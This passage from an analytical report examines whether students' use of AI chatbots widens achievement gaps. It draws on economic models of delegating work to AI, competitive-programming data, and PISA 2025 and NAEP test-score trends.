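For the top to rise, strong students also have to gain something from studying with AI. In the last row they don't, and the top third loses even though few of its members outsource. The Chinese county may be closer to this case, since users there who kept doing their homework scored about the same as non-users. In Sierra Leone, pupils rarely asked the tutor for answers, so the trial mostly measured the gain from studying with it. Both results can be right because the studies measured different parts of the overall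 effect.

### The far top

The number of exceptional students can change a lot even when the average changes little. Suppose marks follow a bell curve, the mean falls by 0.1 SD, the spread grows by 15 percent, and every student keeps the same rank. A student who would have been z SD above the old mean is now 1.15z − 0.1 SD above it. This is an improvement only if 0.15z is more than 0.1, so z must be above about 0.67. About a quarter of students are above that point, so they gain and the rest lose.

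A student who started at +1 SD gains 0.05 SD, while one who started at +2 SD gains 0.20 SD. The table shows the share of students above each original threshold, both in this case and in one where the mean falls by the same amount but the spread shrinks by 15 percent instead of growing.

| Old mark | Share above it before | Spread grows 15% | Spread shrinks 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 15.9% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
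| +2 SD | 2.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| +3 SD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.01% |

In a year group of 100,000 students, the number scoring more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2,300 to 3,400 if scores spread out, or fall to about 700 if they bunched together. The new average would be the same in both cases.

But students' ranks can change. If some of the strongest students outsource while others study, the number of very high scorers can grow even as the top third's average falls. Suppose 60 percent of strong students outsource and lose 0.40 SD, while the other 40 percent study and gain 0.40 SD. Their average drops by 0.08 SD, but the share of all students above the old +2 SD threshold rises from 2.3 to 2.7 percent, because many more students start just below the threshold than just above it. If 80 percent outsource, the share falls to 1.8 percent. In the first case,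 a university that admits only students with very high marks could see more excellent applicants while most strong students were learning less.

### Why strong students might outsource less

Economists have built several models of how students and workers choose between doing a task and handing it to AI. Most predict that more skilled people hand over less, but the reasons differ between models, and so do the predictions about what happens as AI improves.

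*Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) models a student who cares about the finished work and dislikes effort, but ignores future skill. The student does a task only if the result, minus the effort, is worth more than what the chatbot would produce with no effort from them. In the model, students gain skill only through their own effort. A skilled student produces more with the same effort, so is less tempted to use the chatbot.

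In this model, the teacher can't ban AI but can choose the tasks. Some tasks mostly reward effort in applying a given method, such as differentiating a list of functions by a stated rule. Others mostly reward knowing which method to use. Weak students learn most from the tasks that reward effort, but the chatbot does those tasks better than they do. To keep these students working, the teacher has to set tasks that call for less effort, so they learn less. Students who start with more skill gain more skill, and everyone gains less when AI is better.

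Davies then lets AI help with the work as well as replace it. A student might plan a proof, for example, and have the AI fill in the steps. Better AI now makes strong students learn faster, because their own effort achieves more, and weak students learn slower, because delegating becomes more attractive. A worked example compares a student's progress through the same course with an AI tool and with one twice as good. Over 5 tasks, the better tool cuts the skill gained from 1.38 to 1.13 units. Over 20 tasks, it raises the gain from 6.20 to 7.01, because by then the student is skilled enough to use the tool well.

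The prediction that AI will widen the gap between strong and weak performers seems to conflict with studies in which AI narrowed it. Davies answers that those studies measured work done with AI, and that delegating to AI improves weak performers' work the most without changing their skill. This explanation fits the results from the Israeli university, where the lowest-scoring students' marks rose most, but not those from the Chinese county, where the gap narrowed on closed-book exams.

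One possible explanation is that chatbots had become better than nearly all the county's students at their homework. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models correctly answered around 90 percent of questions from school homework, practice papers and mock exams. In Davies's model, students whose skill is below the AI's output will outsource their work whatever tasks they are set. If that is true of the top third as well as the bottom, both groups will outsource, and the stronger students have more to lose.

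*Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (2025) describes a model with a similar dividing line. Students who know more than the AI use it as a helper, and the rest use it as a solver. Making the AI more accurate or able to solve harder problems moves the line up, so fewer students use it as a helper. Greater accuracy also reduces the reward for learning among those who use it as a solver. Under this model, AI would widen gaps while the line ran through the middle of a class, but would stop favouring the top students once the line had passed them.

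Strong students may also put in more effort because they notice when the AI is wrong. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, assume that AI sometimes fails and that skilled people are better at spotting it. If it fails on one task in five, a beginner who can't tell good answers from bad may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble and do no work. An expert notices the failures and does the work on those tasks, and so keeps practising. Because effort builds skill, people can separate over time into a skilled group and an unskilled group, with few in between.

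No split develops if everyone is equally good at checking, because skilled people then need less effort to get the same result, so they put in less than unskilled ones. The expert's extra practice also shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. If the AI failed on one task in fifty, the expert in the example would practise on only one in fifty. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, so this mechanism probably matters more for university-level work or long projects than for homework.

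*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) also finds a split, in a model of workers fitted to economic data, between a high-skill group and a low-skill group that depends entirely on AI. Workers must weigh output today against expertise later, much as students do, but employers pay them for the output, so the result may not carry over to schools.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher choosing between a short-term project with an immediate reward and a long-term one with a larger reward later. In the model, AI helps people with little expertise succeed but prevents them from learning by doing. If resisting temptation takes effort, AI can leave the researcher worse off even if they don't use it. But in some cases AI leads the researcher to acquire more expertise, so AI that replaces practice doesn't necessarily lower skill.

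### Evidence from competitive programming

Data on programmers offer a partial test of whether the strongest people outsource less to AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some reached one of two elite international contests, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for practice records that resembled AI use, with more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Among users who never reached an elite contest, those whose records were one standard deviation closer to this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a shortfall of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who did reach one, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Contestants who started in the AI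 era and moved further towards this pattern before the university contest tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who practise with AI and keep out people who have it practise for them. If so, the elite contestants outsource less partly because those who outsourced didn't qualify. That would be weak evidence that students who were already strong before AI go on to outsource less, which is what the calculation for the top third requires. The pattern is also an uncertain sign of AI use, since improving programmers solve more problems on the first attempt, and the start of the shift towards it didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

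### What the sum leaves out

The formula divides students into those who outsource and those who study, but many do both. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI users who mixed the two did better on every measure a week later than those who mainly had AI write for them, though the groups were small. For students like these, s could stand for the share of work they outsource instead of the share of students who outsource. That works only if the loss is proportional to the work skipped, and it may not be, since a student who outsources only tasks she has already mastered may lose almost nothing.

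The share also changes over time. In the Chinese county, it was much higher among established AI users than among recent starters, so a school that measured s in the first term would underestimate its later value. Not every outsourcer would gain g by switching to study use, since the students who already study with AI may be the ones who benefit most from it.

Another omission is any effect on classmates. Students who outsource their work to AI may distract others or contribute less to lessons, which would lower the marks of students who study. The county's data showed no sign of this among students who never used AI, but those students made up only a fifth of the total.

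Teachers may also change their courses in response to AI. *The Carrot or the Stick?* (Adilov and Cline, 2026) models a teacher who can motivate students with either an easy course and the prospect of a high grade, or a hard course that takes effort to pass. In the model, effort falls as AI becomes more useful for cheating, and beyond a certain level a hard course no longer motivates anyone. If teachers then make courses easier, strong students could lose practice even if they never outsource work to AI. Davies's teacher avoids this problem by designing a course for a single student. In the Chinese county, classes have 50 to 60 students, so tasks chosen to keep the weakest from delegating could leave the strongest with too little to do.

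Finally, the formula treats L as a fixed loss, but losses may compound. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who relies on AI more whenever it outperforms the learner's own work, and whose skill grows with practice and fades without it. Less skill makes the AI look better, which leads to more reliance and still less practice. In the model, learners end up with either high skill and no reliance or no skill and total reliance, and small differences at the start can decide which.

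In one version of the model, skill runs from 0 to 1 and the AI's skill is 0.5. A learner as good as the AI reaches high skill if they initially delegate less than a third of the work, and loses all skill if they delegate more. A learner at 0.8 can safely delegate at least a third. If the AI improves to 0.8, that learner's limit drops to about 11 percent. Better AI therefore puts more of the strong learners at risk, whereas in Davies's model it helps strong learners pull ahead.

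Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations to show what could happen and didn't fit them to data. The Chinese results support part of the model, because homework marks rose at first while exam marks fell gradually. But the exam losses then levelled off, so the county's students who outsourced their work didn't slide towards zero, at least over thirty months.

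## What population test scores show since 2022

If enough students have AI do their work, the lost learning should eventually show up in tests that cover whole countries. The largest of these is PISA, which 15-year-olds in 91 countries and regions took in 2025. They take it under supervision, don't revise for it and aren't graded on it. The previous round was in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so comparing the two rounds covers the years when students took up chatbots.

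### How far the top and the bottom fell

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports the lowest averages in reading, maths and science since PISA began. In the table, the 90th percentile is the score that one student in ten beats, and the 10th percentile is the score that nine in ten beat.

| OECD average | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in 2025 | 461 | 463 | 482 |
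| Change in the average since 2022 | −14 | −9 | −3 (could be chance) |
| Change at the 90th percentile | −13 | −5 | No clear change |
| Change at the 10th percentile | About −16 | About −13 | Lowest since 2006 |
| Change in the gap between them | +3 | +8 | +3 |

The 10th-percentile figures for reading and maths are calculated from the change in the 90th percentile and the change in the gap between the two. In maths, for example, the 90th percentile fell by 5 points and the gap grew by 8, so the 10th percentile fell by about 13. Students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a school year. In maths, weak students in 2025 were therefore more than half a year behind weak students in 2022, and strong students were about a quarter of a year behind their 2022 counterparts.

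In all three subjects, the gap between high and low scorers is now the largest PISA has recorded. This fits the weaker form of Miessler's prediction, in which gaps grow because good students lose least, but not the stronger claim that high achievers gain. Scores at the 90th percentile fell in two subjects and did not change in the third.

In science, there don't seem to be any individual countries where the top rose while the bottom fell, a pattern an OECD average could hide. The share of students at the two highest levels rose clearly in seven systems between 2022 and 2025, including Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and the share of low performers fell in all seven. The closest cases over the whole decade are Korea, Macao, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, where high achievers improved and low achievers didn't, but average scores there went up.

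PISA tests different students each time, so a "high achiever" here is anyone who scored well in that round. The percentiles therefore wouldn't show whether some students who were strong before chatbots arrived had improved while others had dropped out of the top tenth.

The gap between rich and poor students narrowed, while the gap between high and low scorers widened. In reading, students from advantaged families lost 20 points between 2022 and 2025, while those from disadvantaged families lost 4. In maths, advantaged students lost 14 points and disadvantaged students had no clear change. The two gaps can move in opposite directions because family background and scores are only loosely linked. For example, when a student from a rich family drops from the middle of the scale to the bottom, the gap between rich and poor narrows and the gap between high and low scorers widens.

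*PISA 2025*, the OECD education director's summary of the results (Schleicher, 2026), puts the reading gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students at 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. If all these figures cover the same countries, the gap must have grown to about 93 points by 2022 and then shrunk by 16. In that case, advantaged students' scores began to fall more than other students' scores only after 2022. AI is one possible explanation, since frequent users tend to come from better-off families. Another is that advantaged students kept a head start through the pandemic, when their families could pay for help, and have since lost it.

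### Declines that began before chatbots

Science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012. Maths scores stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Thomas (2026), in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, reports that reading scores fell from 501 points in 2012 to 466 in 2025. The science gap also grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025, but only about 3 of those points came after 2022.

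Average PISA reading scores in OECD countries fell by 11 points between 2018 and 2022 and by 14 points between 2022 and 2025. This faster fall would be expected if chatbots added to an existing decline, but many of the students were already weak readers before they could have used one. Schleicher reports that earlier falls in PIRLS, a reading test for children of about nine or ten, foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. The latest PIRLS round he used was in 2021.

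The pandemic is an obvious alternative cause, because the 2025 students were 10 or 11 when it began, but the length of school closures doesn't explain much. Sweden had no closures in the first half of 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica and Colombia had around 20 weeks of closures in the same half-year, and between 2022 and 2025 reading fell by 9 points in Colombia and hardly changed in Costa Rica. Lasting changes in habit, such as more frequent absence, may matter more. Across OECD countries, the share of nine- and ten-year-olds who were absent at least once a fortnight rose from 10.7 percent in 2019 to 14.8 percent in 2023.

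Phones and changing reading habits are harder to separate from AI, since they could do similar damage. The share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social networks has risen by almost 6 percentage points since 2022. In the reading test, success rates fell fastest on tasks with long texts. In a warm-up exercise with simple sentences, the share of students who answered quickly and wrongly rose from nearly 7 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2025. Students might read this way because they are used to AI summaries or because they are used to short videos. Between 2018 and 2022, students were already getting worse at evaluating a text and combining information from several places.

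Students also said they tried less hard on the 2025 test than on earlier ones, so scores may have fallen by more than attainment did. But the decline doesn't come from students tiring sooner. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that in most countries, scores have fallen since 2018 at least as much among students who took the reading test in the first hour as among those who took it in the second.

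Less time on homework is another possible cause of lower scores. Students reported about 1.4 hours a day, which the OECD calculates is 11 percent less than in 2022. This is a separate explanation from AI only if something other than AI caused the decrease. If students finish sooner because a chatbot supplies the answers, as they did in the Chinese county, then AI lowers scores by reducing the time they spend on homework.

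The OECD describes many small causes that add up, including weaker attention, more disruption in class, absence, digital devices and the pandemic, but it doesn't list AI among them.

### National tests in the United States

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the US government's National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), tests national samples of students. Twelfth-graders, aged 17 and 18, took it in early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. NCES's *Average mathematics score decreases for twelfth-graders compared to 2019* reports their math scores by percentile on a scale from 0 to 300.

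| Grade 12 maths | Change from 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −5 |
| 25th percentile | −5 |
| 50th percentile | −4 |
| 75th percentile | −3 |
| 90th percentile | No clear change |
| Average | −3 |

Reading followed the same pattern. NCES's *The Nation’s Report Card Reveals Declining Scores for Students* (2025) reports that scores held steady only at the 90th percentile. NCES's *2024 Reading* reports that grade 8 scores fell at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles. Grade 8 science is the exception, because high scorers' results fell too.

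As in PISA, low scorers lost more than high scorers, but this pattern began before chatbots. Sean Corcoran, an economist of education at Vanderbilt University quoted in Education Week (2026), says that several tests showed US gaps narrowing until about 2012 and then widening. Nobody has established why. Anderson's *The Nation’s Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* summarises a study in which researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Dartmouth date the decline in US test scores to 2013. They found that reading scores fell as much in the years before the pandemic as during it.

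A separate NAEP series for younger students gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because 13-year-olds took its tests in autumn 2022, as ChatGPT came out, and again in autumn 2024. NCES's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025* reports no significant change for 13-year-olds in either subject. Anderson gives an average reading score of 256 both times and an average maths score that fell one point to 270. Changes among the highest and lowest scorers were small enough to be chance. If chatbots had done much harm to American 13-year-olds' scores by late 2024, something else must have roughly offset it.

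Nine-year-olds improved by 4 points in both subjects between 2022 and 2025, mostly because the weakest students did. In maths, the 10th percentile rose by 9 points and the 90th by 1. This split by age is roughly what we would see if AI harmed only students old enough to use it for homework. On the ALEKS maths platform, the time students spent on word problems fell most in high school and not at all at ages ten and eleven. But the pandemic would produce the same split. The nine-year-olds were in preschool when it began, and an expert quoted in Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026) points out that they learned the basics in class with little disruption.

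Reading for pleasure has been declining for much longer. According to NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), 35 percent of 13-year-olds read for fun almost every day in 1984, 17 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in the latest round.

The US education secretary, quoted by K-12 Dive, said that the gap in PISA reading scores between the country's best and worst performers had widened by 50 points since 2015. But too few American schools gave complete responses in 2025. According to Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026), the OECD warned that it couldn't rule out bias in the US results or determine the direction of any bias.

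### Do students who use AI score lower?

In PISA 2025, students who said in the questionnaire that they don't use AI to summarise set reading, research a new topic or draft written work scored around 20 points higher in science than students who do, a difference of about a year's learning. Students who regularly draft with AI scored lower than those who don't by 29 points in Canada and 36 in New Zealand, but higher by 24 points in Thailand and 21 in Macao.

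The results differ when students use AI more generally "to help me learn". After adjusting for family background, the OECD found that students who do this about once a week score about the same as those who never do. Students who use it almost daily score lower, as do those who use it, but no more than twice a month. Yet a student who asks a chatbot for help a few times a year can't have lost much learning by it. Similarly, students who use AI for summaries and research every week or month do better than those who do so once or twice a year. Part of the difference between users and non-users must therefore come from differences between the students themselves.

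An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose a school has 100 strong students who average 520 points and 100 weak ones who average 440, and AI has no effect on anyone's learning. Half of the strong students draft with AI, and three-quarters of the weak ones do, because they find writing harder. The 125 users then average 472 points and the 75 non-users average 493. The difference is 21 points, almost exactly the gap in PISA.

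Schleicher suggests that struggling students may rely on AI more, but this isn't certain. Frequent users come from better-off families, whose children tend to score higher, and in the Chinese county the top third of students were slightly more likely to take up AI than the bottom third. If stronger students also took up AI more elsewhere, the comparison would understate the harm. PISA tests each student only once, so it can't show how well users were doing before they started using AI.

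About six in ten students say their teachers have asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Among these students, those who use AI to help them learn at least weekly score slightly higher than non-users and occasional users. But once the OECD accounts for the background of students and schools, students whose teachers have asked them to do this don't score higher on average than other students.

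Students in education systems that use AI more tend to score lower in science, and AI use accounts for about 16 percent of the differences in scores between systems. The OECD thinks that weaker systems may have adopted AI faster to compensate. Among high-scoring systems, Korea and Singapore use AI frequently, while Japan and Estonia use it less.

Changes in scores are more informative than levels, because they leave out how good a country's schools were to begin with. Schleicher lists ten systems where more than 40 percent of students draft written work with AI at least weekly. Nine of them also have reading scores from 2022:

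| System | Change in reading since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Philippines | +20 |
| Türkiye | +16 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 |
| Thailand | +13 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 |
| Mongolia | −4 |
| Singapore | −8 |
| Ukrainian regions | −8 |
| Macao | −9 |
| OECD average | −14 |

All nine did better than the OECD average. If drafting with AI were the main reason for the fall in reading, they should have done worse. Several started from low scores and may have been catching up for other reasons, such as better access to schooling, so their results don't rule out harm from AI.

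The widening gap between high and low scorers doesn't match differences in AI use between countries either. The gap grew in all three subjects on average across the OECD, but in only four individual education systems: Singapore, Japan, Latvia and North Macedonia. Students in Singapore use AI heavily for schoolwork, while those in Japan use it little.

### Looking for a loss the size of the Chinese county's

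Strömberg and colleagues estimated that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average monthly exam mark in the Chinese county they studied by nearly 10 percent, or about 0.35 standard deviations on the single-subject scale. On PISA, where a standard deviation is roughly 100 points, an equal loss would be about 35 points, or nearly two years of learning.

Few countries' scores fell by nearly that much. Of the 74 systems with comparable scores in all three subjects, only Latvia, Israel and Guatemala lost 35 points or more in reading between 2022 and 2025. None lost that much in maths, where the largest fall was 27 points, in Malta. In the United Kingdom, reading and maths scores barely changed and science rose by 12 points.

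The county's estimate could still be right. Monthly exams test what students have just studied, so skipping homework lowers their marks quickly. PISA tests skills built up over many years, so it is more like the county's entrance exams, where the average across all students fell by 5 to 6 percent. If marks on those exams are about as spread out as on the monthly ones, this is about 20 PISA points. Students in many OECD countries probably also use AI less than students in the county, which would make the expected loss smaller still. A loss of around 10 points could easily be hidden in the falls in reading and maths.

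The results by subject are harder to reconcile. In the county, AI users lost 22 percent in science and maths but only 9 percent in Chinese. In PISA, science hardly changed, while reading, the closest match to a school's own-language lessons, fell the most. If outsourced homework had been the main cause in OECD countries, science would probably have fallen at least as much as reading. But the tests differ. PISA's science questions require students to weigh evidence and explain everyday events, which may depend less on recent homework than a science exam in China does.

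The best-known scores from China itself come from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which enter PISA together. In 2025 they averaged 612 in maths, 527 in reading and 597 in science, the highest maths and science scores anywhere. In 2018, when they last had results, they averaged 591, 555 and 590. Maths rose by 21 points over the years when Chinese students took up chatbots, while reading fell by 28. These are four of China's richest areas, and many other things could have changed in seven years, but a collapse in maths like the county's would be hard to miss.

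School-leaving exams are of limited use for tracking changes in attainment. China's gaokao and Zhongkao have new papers every year, so a fall in raw marks could mean a harder paper. In England, exam boards set the grade boundaries for GCSEs and A-levels each year to keep results comparable with earlier years, which would largely hide a loss shared by the whole country. Strömberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing AI users with non-users who sat the same paper. A national exam system could do the same if it asked students about their AI use and matched the answers to their earlier marks.
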